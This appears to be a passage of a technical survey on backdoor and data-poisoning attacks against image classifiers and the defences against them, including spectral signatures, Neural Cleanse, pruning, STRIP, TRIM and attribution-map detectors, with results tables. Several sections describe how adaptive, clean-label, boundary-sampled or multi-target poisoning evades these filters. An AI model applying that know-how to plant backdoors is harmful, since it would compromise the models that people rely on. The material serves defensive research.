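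Many filters rely on the assumption that poisoned and clean images separate in the model's features, as the same 2023 paper notes. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirms this separation in a wide range of earlier attacks, then presents "adaptive" attacks without it.

Separation is also harder to detect when there are few poisoned images. Tran and colleagues proved that their filter works if

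$$\Delta^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{p}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the average features of the poisoned and clean images, $\sigma^2$ limits how much either group varies in any direction, and $p$ is the poisoned share of the class. At 10% of the class, the averages have to be about 7.7$\sigma$ apart. At 0.1%, they have to be 77$\sigma$ apart. The filter can succeed without meeting this condition, but a handful of images adds very little to the variation within a class. The main direction may then reflect something innocent, such as the difference between planes in the sky and planes on a runway.

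Filters can miss poisoned images with clean labels even when there are many of them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test of spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned without a change of label. The filter was applied to the correct class and could flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones.

The attacker's choice of images also affects detection. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, He, Xing and colleagues (2023) noticed that randomly chosen images tend to be typical of their original class, so they stand out after relabelling. They compared random images with images near the decision boundary between the original class and the target. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images (0.2% of the whole set), before and after filtering with spectral signatures.

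| Trigger | Random, unfiltered | Random, filtered | Boundary, unfiltered | Boundary, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 0.5% | 93.6% | 20.2% |
| Blended | 89.7% | 43.7% | 86.5% | 55.7% |
| Adaptive blended | 76.5% | 62.0% | 73.6% | 70.1% |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.7% |

Boundary images made the attack slightly weaker without a filter but stronger with one. The filter still stopped most of the patch attack, and it failed against the adaptive patch even with random images. Boundary images gave a smaller advantage when the victim used a different network from the surrogate, raising the filtered patch attack's success rate from 1.9% to 11.8%.

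### Looking at gradients

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, look at how the model's output depends on its features. For each image, they average the gradient of the labelled class's score over every feature map in a layer, which is how Grad-CAM computes its weights. This gives a vector $g_i$, which they compare with the vector $g_0$ of an image they know to be clean:

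$$\theta_i = \arccos\left(\frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

In a clean class, most gradient vectors point in similar directions. In the target class they spread out, because the model has two ways of arriving at the label. The filter picks out classes with an unusually wide spread and repeatedly removes the images whose gradients are furthest from the clean direction.

Yuan and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the whole training set poisoned, or 5% for clean-label attacks. Each cell shows recall, then the false-alarm rate.

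| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Activation gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0% / 0% | 16.8% / 1.3% | 90.1% / 0.03% |
| Blended image | 0% / 0% | 28.0% / 0.05% | 99.98% / 0.02% |
| Stripes, clean-label | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1.6% | 100% / 0.04% |
| Warped image | 0% / 2.8% | 0.9% / 3.0% | 97.8% / 0.3% |
| Different trigger for each image | 0% / 3.3% | 1.5% / 2.9% | 88.3% / 1.1% |

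Across all 12 attacks, filtering by activation gradients found an average of 96.7% of the poisoned images, with a false-alarm rate of 0.17%. On Tiny ImageNet, the averages over eight attacks were 99.9% and 0.14%.

These results probably understate how well the older filters work. With the blended trigger, the rates imply that spectral signatures flagged about 1,420 images. Nearly all were poisoned, but the dataset contained 5,000 poisoned images, so the filter's recall couldn't have exceeded 28%. Activation clustering treats the smaller cluster as poisoned, but the target class contained about as many poisoned images as clean ones. When Yuan and colleagues spread the patch attack over five target classes, activation clustering's recall rose from 0% to 97.5%.

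The last two rows are stronger evidence against spectral signatures. Most of the images the method flagged there were clean, so letting it flag more images wouldn't have helped much. When the trigger varies from image to image, the poisoned images may not form one tight group.

Recall with activation gradients also fell less at low poisoning rates. With 0.5% of the whole set poisoned (250 images), it was around 90% for most attacks, while activation clustering found almost none of the poisoned images. The main tests used ten verified clean images per class, but recall usually stayed above 90% with only one per class.

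### Making the picture brighter

A filter can also make brighter copies of an image by multiplying every pixel by a number between 2 and 12. An ordinary photograph soon becomes unrecognisable and the prediction changes, but a strong trigger may survive and keep the prediction the same. The fraction of copies that keep the original prediction is the image's scaled prediction consistency.

In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) found two weaknesses in the basic filter. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so brightening an image can make a pale trigger disappear into a white background. Dark objects keep their shape when brightened, which makes some clean images look suspicious. With a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, the filter found 12.7% of the poisoned images and flagged 18.3% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing.

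Their improved version searches for a mask that covers the effective part of the trigger. It alternates between estimating which images are poisoned and adjusting the mask. It brightens only what the mask leaves visible, and it needs no clean examples or hand-picked threshold. The table shows results with 10% of the whole set poisoned, including the ASR after Pal and colleagues deleted the flagged images and retrained the model.

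| Dataset and trigger | Recall | False alarms | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 100% | 15.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 99.9% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, warped | 87.9% | 11.3% | 32.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, blended | 97.9% | 0.6% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet subset, blended | 93.5% | 0.3% | 89.3% |

In the last row, the detection figures are excellent, but the backdoor remains nearly intact. The 6.5% of poisoned images that the filter missed made up about 0.65% of the original training set, enough for many attacks. High recall is therefore not enough when the attacker has poisoned far more images than necessary.

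On CIFAR-10, deleting the flagged images also lowered clean accuracy by six to nine points. That seems like a large drop for losing 10% to 16% of the clean images, so the wrongly flagged images may have included many unusual ones that were important for accuracy. The filter did little better than chance against DFST, an attack that hides its trigger in more abstract features.

### Comparing images with verified examples

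Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that somebody has already confirmed a few poisoned images. Their default reference set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A network trained on separate photographs measures how similar each training image is to each reference image. The estimated probability that image $i$ is poisoned is then

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\beta s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_{ij}}}$$

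where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity to reference image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and $\beta$ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE deletes an image if the result is at least 0.5. With two poisoned references and 20 clean ones, the poisoned ones need an average weight ten times as large.

Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoors with 10% of one class poisoned (1% of the whole training set). Three of them poisoned the unusual images that Nguyen and colleagues' method selects. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and *FLARE* (2024) describes a filter that clusters activations from all hidden layers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after filtering and retraining.

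| Attack | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 13.1% |
| Selected images, patch | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% | 27.2% |
| Selected images, blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% | 46.2% |
| Selected images, stripes | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% | 34.0% |

FLARE discarded so much data that clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%, although its other figures look best. SAGE kept accuracy between 93% and 95%. It was the only filter that substantially weakened all four attacks without severely reducing accuracy, but an ASR of 46.2% is still unsafe.

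The main difficulty is getting the two poisoned examples. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images with altered features and unchanged labels. The choice of clean examples also matters. In tests on poisoning without triggers, choosing them at random rather than evenly across classes raised the number of clean images deleted from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

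### Working back from a bad prediction

A defender may discover a backdoor only when the finished model makes a strange mistake. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with one test image that the model got wrong and uses influence functions to look for the training images responsible. It also needs the trained model and the training set, but no knowledge of the trigger.

Simply ranking the training images by influence worked poorly. With a patch trigger and 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it found 67.1% of them, and only 2.8% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Δ-Influence measures how the scores change instead:

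1. Compute each training image's influence on the bad prediction.
2. Blur, rotate or recolour the test image, and pair it with a random label.
3. Compute the influence scores again, and repeat with other changes.
4. Flag the training images whose influence drops sharply nearly every time.
5. Delete the flagged images and retrain.

The changes break the link between the trigger and the target label, so the poisoned images lose their influence together, while clean images show no consistent pattern. On the same patch attack, recall rose to 99.1%, and 17.6% of the flagged images were poisoned. Removing all the flagged images would still delete roughly 2,300 clean ones. Across three kinds of poisoning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, retraining brought the attacks' success rate below 5% in all six cases, while the best of the other methods did so in three.

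Witches' Brew, one of the three attacks, has no trigger and makes the model misclassify a single chosen image. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the attack's poisoned images, but deleting those stopped the attack completely. Deleting the other 80.6% left its success rate at 100%. The attack evidently depended on a small share of the poisoned images, which influence scores identified despite low recall.

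Starting from a known poisoned training image was less reliable and failed on the CIFAR-10 version of Witches' Brew. Starting from more bad predictions helped. On Imagenette with a patch, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49.0% with one triggered test image to 66.7% with five.

### Fifty poisoned images among 50,000

Suppose 50 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, and a filter has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags

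$$0.90 \times 50 = 45 \text{ poisoned images} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05 \times 49{,}950 \approx 2{,}498 \text{ clean ones.}$$

Fewer than one in 50 flagged images is poisoned. There are 999 clean images for every poisoned one, so even if the filter wrongly flags only a small percentage of the clean images, they far outnumber the poisoned images it catches.

Li and colleagues tested the spectral signatures filter on CIFAR-10 with 500 images poisoned using a faint frequency-based trigger. The filter found 88.3% of the poisoned images, but only 1.3% of the images it flagged were poisoned. This implies that it flagged about 34,000 images, or two thirds of the dataset.

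In the example, the defender could delete all 2,543 flagged images. Losing 5% of the clean data is often tolerable, unless the false alarms fall mostly on rare kinds of image. But five poisoned images would remain. Lukas and Kerschbaum created a working backdoor with five images when they changed the labels, though five correctly labelled images with a plain patch would probably do very little.

A defender can also realistically check the flagged images by hand, since there are only 2,543 of them, compared with 50,000. This should work well for attacks that change labels, but much less well for clean-label attacks. If the check confirms even two poisoned images, the defender can use them as references for SAGE.

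A second filter could shorten the list first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both filters would flag about 41 poisoned and 125 clean images, so roughly one in four images on the shorter list would be poisoned. Two filters that both rely on separation in feature space will probably make many of the same mistakes, so it is better to combine filters that use different signals. The shorter list is useful for inspection, but deleting only those images would leave nine or ten poisoned ones in the training set, and the defender might then have to repair the model after training.

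## What do trigger reconstruction, model repair and input screening catch?

If a dataset filter misses some poisoned images, or the defender downloads a model without its training data, the defender has to deal with the backdoor in the trained model. Reconstructing the trigger can show whether there is a backdoor and which class it targets. The defender can also repair the model by removing or retraining part of it, or leave it unchanged and screen each input as it arrives. All three approaches can work well against a small patch with a fixed position and a single target class, but they have more trouble with other triggers.

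### Reconstructing the trigger

In a model with the yellow-square backdoor, changing a few pixels is enough to turn almost any sign into a speed-limit sign. Turning every sign into some other class would normally take a much larger change. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, built a test on this difference. For every class $c$, the defender searches for a pattern $T_c$ and a mask $M_c$ that send clean images to that class:

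$$\min_{M_c,\,T_c}\; \sum_x \ell\left(f\left((1-M_c)\odot x + M_c\odot T_c\right),\, c\right) + \lambda\,\|M_c\|_1$$

The mask sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to $c$, and the second penalises large masks.

The result is one mask size $s_c$ for each class. The defender then checks whether any of them is unusually small, using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median:

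$$I_c = \frac{|s_c - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. Suppose the ten masks have sizes 12, 60, 62, 65, 70, 72, 74, 78, 80 and 85. The median is 71 and the MAD is 8, which becomes 11.9 when multiplied by the constant. The smallest mask is 59 below the median, so it scores 59/11.9, or about 5, above the usual cut-off of 2. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) found that the search sometimes gets stuck on an abnormally large mask, which causes false alarms. It therefore applies the test only to masks smaller than the median.

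To remove the backdoor, the defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels and briefly retrains the model on them. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 with three small, fixed triggers and two networks. In all six cases, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from at least 95.6% to at most 1.4%, and clean accuracy fell by one to nine percentage points.

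This search is poorly suited to triggers spread over the whole picture, because the penalty favours small masks. It also has trouble with input-dependent triggers, which change from picture to picture, because there is no single pattern to find.

### Removing the neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) prunes the neurons that respond least to clean images, then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data. This removed most targeted backdoors completely. On a traffic-sign backdoor designed to cause any wrong answer, it lowered the ASR only from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared for pruning.

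But a neuron that is quiet on clean images doesn't necessarily belong to the backdoor, especially if the defender has only a few images to test it with. Guan and colleagues instead measure how much each neuron contributes to the backdoor. They use Shapley values, with neurons as the players and the ASR as the output they share:

1. Reconstruct the trigger, much as in *Neural Cleanse*, and add it to the available clean images.
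2. Remove neurons one at a time in random order, and record how much each removal lowers the ASR.
3. Average each neuron's effect over many orders.
4. Remove the neurons with the highest averages and fine-tune the model.

To save time, they stop recording once the ASR falls below a threshold such as 20%, and in later rounds they usually remove the most promising neurons first. After 50 orders, 46 of their top 50 neurons were among the top 70 in a reference calculation with 5,000 orders.

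The table shows results with only one clean image per class. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the ASR.

| Dataset and trigger | No defence | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Shapley pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 86.1% / 99.6% | 35.4% / 10.2% | 79.0% / 46.3% | 85.6% / 0.1% |
| Traffic signs, patch | 97.0% / 99.6% | 96.3% / 6.2% | 96.7% / 4.8% | 96.9% / 0.5% |
| Traffic signs, warped image | 98.2% / 98.1% | 37.9% / 10.8% | 97.9% / 97.1% | 97.5% / 0.9% |
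| Digits, input-dependent | 99.4% / 99.4% | 98.1% / 2.7% | 99.3% / 43.6% | 99.3% / 0.2% |

Having only about ten clean images is a harsh test for the older methods. Li, Zhai and colleagues used 5,000 to prune a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, which reduced the ASR to 0.7% and accuracy by less than one percentage point. Still, with equal numbers of clean images, *Neural Cleanse* removed most of the patch backdoor on traffic signs but almost none of the warped one, as one would expect from a method that favors small masks.

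Shapley pruning removed about 1% of the neurons, compared with about 25% for fine-pruning. It also relies on a reconstructed trigger, and the reconstructions differed from the real triggers in shape and colour. Using the real trigger instead hardly changed the results, so a rough copy is evidently good enough for finding the right neurons, even when it isn't good enough for retraining. But the defender must still identify the target class, which could be difficult if there are several targets.

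### Mixing the input with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) screens inputs while the model is in use. It makes several copies of an input, mixes each with a different image, and averages the entropy of the model's predictions to measure their uncertainty. A photograph of a frog mixed with trucks and ships usually gives uncertain, varied predictions. If the photograph has a trigger patch that survives the mixing, the model keeps predicting the target class with high confidence. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, while one with 99% on a single class and 1% on another has an entropy of 0.06. STRIP flags an input if its average entropy falls below a threshold.

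STRIP needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any architecture. However, as *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) explains, it relies on the trigger working on any input. A trigger made for one particular picture may stop working when STRIP mixes in another picture. Mixing also weakens faint triggers, so a pattern blended in at 20% strength has only 10% strength in an equal mix. STRIP failed against the striped trigger on hard samples and the SHAP-placed radio trigger. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports another failure, though it tested only 20 images from one class.

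### Moving or shrinking the input

A simpler defence is to change every input slightly before classifying it. Li, Zhai and colleagues trained models on images with a 3 × 3 square in the bottom-right corner. When they moved the square two or three pixels at test time, the ASR fell from 100% to below 50%. The square had always been in the same place during training, so nothing had trained the models to respond to it the same way elsewhere.

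A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can still move it by changing the whole image. Li, Zhai and colleagues either flipped each image left to right or shrank it by four pixels and placed it at a random position within a black border. The table shows the ASR on VGG-19. The last column gives the results when the poisoned training images had also been randomly flipped and shrunk.

| Trigger | No defence | Flip | Shrink | Shrink, after training with random changes |
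|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 100% |
| Faint patch | 100% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 98.7% |
| Symmetrical, clean-label | 95.6% | 95.7% | 3.7% | 90.9% |

Flipping can't disable a symmetrical trigger, because the flipped image has the same trigger in the same place. Shrinking worked on all three but lowered clean accuracy by three to four points. The random changes during training restored the attack because the model learned to respond to the trigger at many positions and sizes. The same training made the backdoor work on photographs of printed images, where distance and angle also change the trigger.

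The ordinary triggers in this experiment were probably more fragile than they would be in practice. Li, Zhai and colleagues added the trigger after the usual random cropping, so it always appeared in the same place. A real victim would crop and flip images that already contained the trigger, which would accidentally make the backdoor somewhat more robust. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found signs of this on CIFAR-10 in *BackdoorBench*. A backdoor trained with a patch in the top-left corner also responded to one in the top-right corner, but not to one at the bottom, which is consistent with training that flips images left to right.

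### Filling in suspicious regions

TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), tries to remove only the trigger instead of changing the whole picture. It needs no clean data and no access to the model beyond its predictions. TRIM divides the picture into regions, ignores any that cover more than a quarter of the picture, and replaces the others one at a time with plausible content. If replacing a region changes the prediction, TRIM marks that region. It then replaces all the marked regions together and has the model classify the result.

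On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the whole training set poisoned, TRIM lowered the average ASR of five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%. Shrinking and padding lowered it to 8.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8% with TRIM and to 73.3% with shrinking. On ImageNet-10, the average ASR was 5.1% with TRIM and 38.4% with shrinking, although one of the five attacks barely worked there even without a defense. With TRIM, ASR stayed below 6% in tests of four attacks at poisoning rates from 5% to 20%.

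TRIM was less effective against input-dependent triggers, reducing the ASR from 98.1% to 16.3%. It also probably wouldn't work on a faint pattern covering the whole picture, because filling in one small region would leave most of the pattern in place. One of the five attacks used a blended trigger, but the main comparison used triggers of 3 × 3 pixels, apparently for that attack too.

Filling in a region can be slow. A diffusion model, which gives the most realistic results, took 5.9 seconds per reconstruction, while a simple method took 0.02 seconds. TRIM keeps a record of regions it has already checked, so after 1,000 images it had to fill in only 28% of the candidate regions on ImageNet-10 and 10% on CIFAR-10.

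### One trigger, several target classes

Most defences are designed for attacks with a single target class. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which one trigger has several target classes. The attacker divides the classes into groups and gives each group its own target, so the same trigger, such as a white square, might make the model classify cats as trucks and ships as frogs.

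The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the whole training set poisoned, averaged over five runs. IBD-PSC enlarges some of the network's internal parameters and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Wang, Tian and colleagues used it to pick out suspicious training images, then made the model unlearn them.

| Target classes | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | IBD-PSC | Anti-Backdoor Learning |
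|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 90.3% | 79.3% | 5.9% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 86.0% | 71.5% | 43.0% | 78.4% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 47.1% | 51.6% | 81.2% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 86.4% | 5.8% | 72.5% | 79.0% |

*Neural Cleanse* failed once the attack had a second target class. It looks for a small change that sends all images to one class, but this trigger sends them to different classes. The reconstructed masks were all of similar size, so the outlier test found nothing. Wang, Tian and colleagues didn't test STRIP, but it would probably have trouble too, because mixing in another picture can change which group the input seems to belong to.

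Unlike the other defences, fine-pruning worked with one target and again with ten. The extended version of the paper (2025) argues that pruning fails with several targets because the model must recognise the original class before it can output the wrong one, so the backdoor shares neurons with normal classification. This explanation should apply to ten targets as well. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 40 points at eight targets, so pruning seems to have worked in some runs and failed in others.

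Using more targets lowers the ASR, because the model has more to learn. With 0.2% of the whole set poisoned, the ASR was 87.8% for one target, 50.7% for five and 43.8% for ten. Wang, Tian and colleagues recovered part of the loss by grouping similar classes and giving each group a target that looks very different. With ten targets and 0.6% poisoned, the ASR of this version stayed between 50.9% and 84.8% under all six defences they tried.

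TRIM seems to handle such attacks better. It cut the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 4.6% when every class had its own wrong target. TRIM checks only whether filling in a region changes the model's prediction, so the number of targets matters much less than whether the trigger is confined to a small region.

### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

Many repair methods that work on convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked at how these models represent a trigger internally. They ran $n$ images through a model with and without the trigger and averaged the difference in activations at each layer $l$:

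$$r^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^l(T(x_i)) - h^l(x_i)\right)$$

where $h^l$ gives the activations and $T$ adds the trigger. Adding this vector to the activations of clean images often made the model choose the target class. To remove the backdoor, they chose the most representative layer, scaled its vector to length one, giving $\hat r$, and subtracted that direction from the weight matrices that write to the model's running representation of the image:

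$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W$$

Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Only one attack survived, a blended image on CIFAR-100. These results are good evidence that a single direction controls most of these backdoors, but the method isn't yet a practical defence because finding the direction requires the trigger.

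Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone. They measured how closely the weights of the early layers line up with the final layer's weights for each class, because a backdoor may create a shortcut between them. The test takes about a minute per model. It easily found backdoors triggered by warped images or reduced colour palettes but missed patch triggers entirely. It could therefore complement *Neural Cleanse*, which is best at finding patches.

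### How the poisoning rate changes the rankings

*BackdoorBench* compares 12 attacks and 16 defences on four datasets and four networks, with 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole training set poisoned. At 5%, most defences removed the *BadNets* patch, but the blended image remained difficult on all four datasets. The defences responded to the poisoning rate in different ways on CIFAR-10:

| Defences | ASR left as the poisoning rate rises |
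|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures, Channel Lipschitz Pruning | Usually rises |
| Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse | Often highest at middling rates, then falls |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning, I-BAU | Low at all five rates, with a few exceptions |

Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights, and I-BAU retrains the model against adversarial changes to its inputs. Both defenses work better when the training data contains more poison, because the backdoor then stands out more.

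Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute the odd pattern for fine-tuning to how well the model already fits the clean images set aside for fine-tuning. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the model classified 99% of these images correctly, so fine-tuning changed the model little. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning altered its neurons much more.

Anti-Backdoor Learning, which makes the model unlearn the images it learned suspiciously fast, showed the sharpest reversal. Against the label-consistent attack, all 500 images it picked were clean at a 5% poisoning rate, and all 500 were poisoned at 10%. A ranking of defenses at one rate would therefore be misleading at the other, and an attacker can choose the rate.

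### What a low attack success rate can miss

A low ASR after repair means the tested trigger no longer produces the target class, but the backdoor may still be there in a weaker form. Li, Zhai and colleagues found that a single pass of fine-tuning could reactivate a backdoor they had pruned, so they left out the fine-tuning half of fine-pruning. A customer who fine-tuned a repaired model on new data might also reactivate the backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues (2024) in which small adversarial changes to the input reactivated backdoors in repaired models.

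The ASR can also be low because the repair has ruined the model. In one of Guan and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, fine-pruning reduced the ASR to 0.8% but also reduced clean accuracy to 17%. *BackdoorBench* therefore also measures how often a repaired model classifies triggered images correctly. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, when repaired models stopped assigning triggered images to the target class, they usually classified them correctly. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they often chose another wrong class.

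Researchers can measure the attack success rate because they planted the trigger. A defender usually has only a reconstruction, and retraining a model to ignore that reconstruction may not affect the real trigger. With the warped traffic signs, clean accuracy was 97.9% after *Neural Cleanse*'s repair, but the real trigger still worked 97.1% of the time.

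## Can attribution maps reveal a backdoor, or be made to hide it?

The yellow-square backdoor makes a model classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. An attribution map for "speed limit" should be brightest on the digits of a real speed-limit sign, but on the square of a doctored stop sign. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could look for maps that concentrate on an unexpected part of the image. These would be maps of the suspect model, whereas attackers use maps of a clean model to decide where to put the trigger.

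### Checking the map of every input

Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, built a detector that runs while the model is in use. It needs full access to the model and a small set of clean images, but no examples of the trigger. It handles each input in four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for the model's prediction, using a version of SHAP designed for neural networks.
2. Compare it with maps of clean images, using a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns what normal examples look like and flags anything else.
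3. If the SVM flags the map, cut out the features that score more than two standard deviations above the map's average.
4. Paste those features into 100 clean images from other classes. If at least half of them now get the same prediction as the input, treat the input as triggered.

MISA starts with the pixels. If it finds nothing there, it repeats the procedure on the network's inner layers.

Kiourti and colleagues tested MISA on 376 backdoored models with fixed triggers, and on 33 more whose triggers varied in pattern and position. They poisoned 1% of the whole training set, or 10% for traffic signs. With fixed triggers, MISA caught 97% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 15.5% of clean ones. The table compares MISA with STRIP, which mixes each input with other images.

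| Dataset | STRIP: caught | STRIP: false alarms | MISA: caught | MISA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 49.8% | 1.8% | 90.8% | 0.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.9% | 0.6% | 97.6% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 3.0% | 98.6% | 15.0% |
| GTSRB | 26.2% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 18.7% |

MISA catches far more, but its false alarms are a serious problem. If one input in a thousand carried a trigger, only about one alarm in 160 would be genuine. MISA also flagged 14.7% of ordinary images on models with no backdoor, so an alarm is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Most of these false alarms come from checking the inner layers, since checking only the pixels flagged 2.8%. The strongest inner features of a real speed-limit sign are probably enough to make the model classify other pictures as speed-limit signs too.

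MISA relies mostly on the pasting test to detect triggers. The SVM alone flagged about 70% of clean images, because Kiourti and colleagues deliberately made it oversensitive. On 23 traffic-sign models, leaving out the SVM raised the false-alarm rate only from 12.7% to 19.1% and slightly increased the share of triggered inputs caught. MISA is also slow, taking 93 to 290 milliseconds on average to check an input, depending on the dataset, or about 91 times as long as classifying it.

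### Clustering the maps of a training set

A defender can also compute maps for the training images and look for a group that the model classifies for a different reason from the rest. In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant. They kept the pixels accounting for 99% of the score and split the maps of one class into two clusters. Their distance measure compares the shapes of the bright regions but ignores position and rotation, so two images with the same sticker in different places count as similar.

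The test used German traffic signs, with a 3 × 3 sticker that made the model classify "speed limit 50" signs as "speed limit 80". The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% at every poisoning rate in the table. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images found, followed by the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Share of target class poisoned | Activation clustering | Heatmap clustering |
|---|---|---|
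| 33% | 90.8% / 3.3% | 99.9% / 0% |
| 15% | 99.3% / 27.5% | 100% / 0% |
| 10% | 96.2% / 13.8% | 92.9% / 0% |
| 5% | 20.7% / 40.1% | 90.8% / 0.1% |
| 2% | 0% / 46.0% | 0% / 46.1% |

Heatmap clustering was much better at 5% and useless at 2%. The last row suggests that the algorithm split the clean images roughly in half and put all the poisoned ones in the half it didn't flag. In a clean-label attack at the same rate, heatmap clustering found every poisoned image but also flagged 45.6% of the clean ones. This is probably the same failure, except that the poisoned images ended up in the flagged half.

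Heatmap clustering also worked well on clean-label attacks, finding at least 96% of the poisoned images when they made up 5% or more of the class. Fainter stickers were harder to detect. With 33% of the class poisoned and the sticker at about a quarter of full strength, heatmap clustering found 74.1% of the poisoned images and activation clustering found 90.4%, though heatmap clustering had a lower false alarm rate (1.0% against 7.1%).

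Schulth and colleagues assume that the defender already knows which class is suspicious. Their method also takes far longer than activation clustering, so they suggest running clustering first and using heatmaps only where it finds something.

### Which maps find a known trigger?

Both detectors depend on the attribution map highlighting the trigger. Yang and colleagues test whether maps do this in BackX, their backdoor-based benchmark for attribution methods. They compute a map for a triggered image, then replace the highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean original. If the map has located the trigger correctly, this removes the trigger and the attack fails. They also measure trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the highest-scoring ones.

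Yang and colleagues compared how well nine attribution methods found backdoor triggers on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet. Methods that score individual pixels generally did better than Grad-CAM and a related method, which score coarse regions. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, and they found triggers better when the researchers ignored the sign of each score. Methods related to Integrated Gradients did best on GTSRB and were more consistent across datasets.

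Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on chest X-rays in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*. They poisoned 10% of the training set with grey squares, circles or computed patterns, and every attack had an ASR above 95%. The table shows results for square triggers on X-rays 299 pixels wide. The first figure in each cell is the overlap between the trigger and the region the map highlights, where 1 is a perfect match. The second is how often replacing that region with the original pixels restored the original prediction.

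| Method | Corner, 20 pixels wide | Corner, 60 pixels wide | Centre, 20 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.37 / 68% | 0.14 / 20% | 0.40 / 85% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 / 57% | 0.21 / 18% | 0.67 / 79% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 / 56% | 0.13 / 13% | 0.20 / 22% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.14 / 31% | 0.12 / 12% | 0.50 / 49% |
| Occlusion | 0.22 / 42% | 0.54 / 16% | 0.65 / 55% |
| Feature ablation | 0.33 / 96% | 0.44 / 58% | 0.16 / 11% |
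| LIME | 0.50 / 76% | 0.37 / 24% | 0.71 / 88% |

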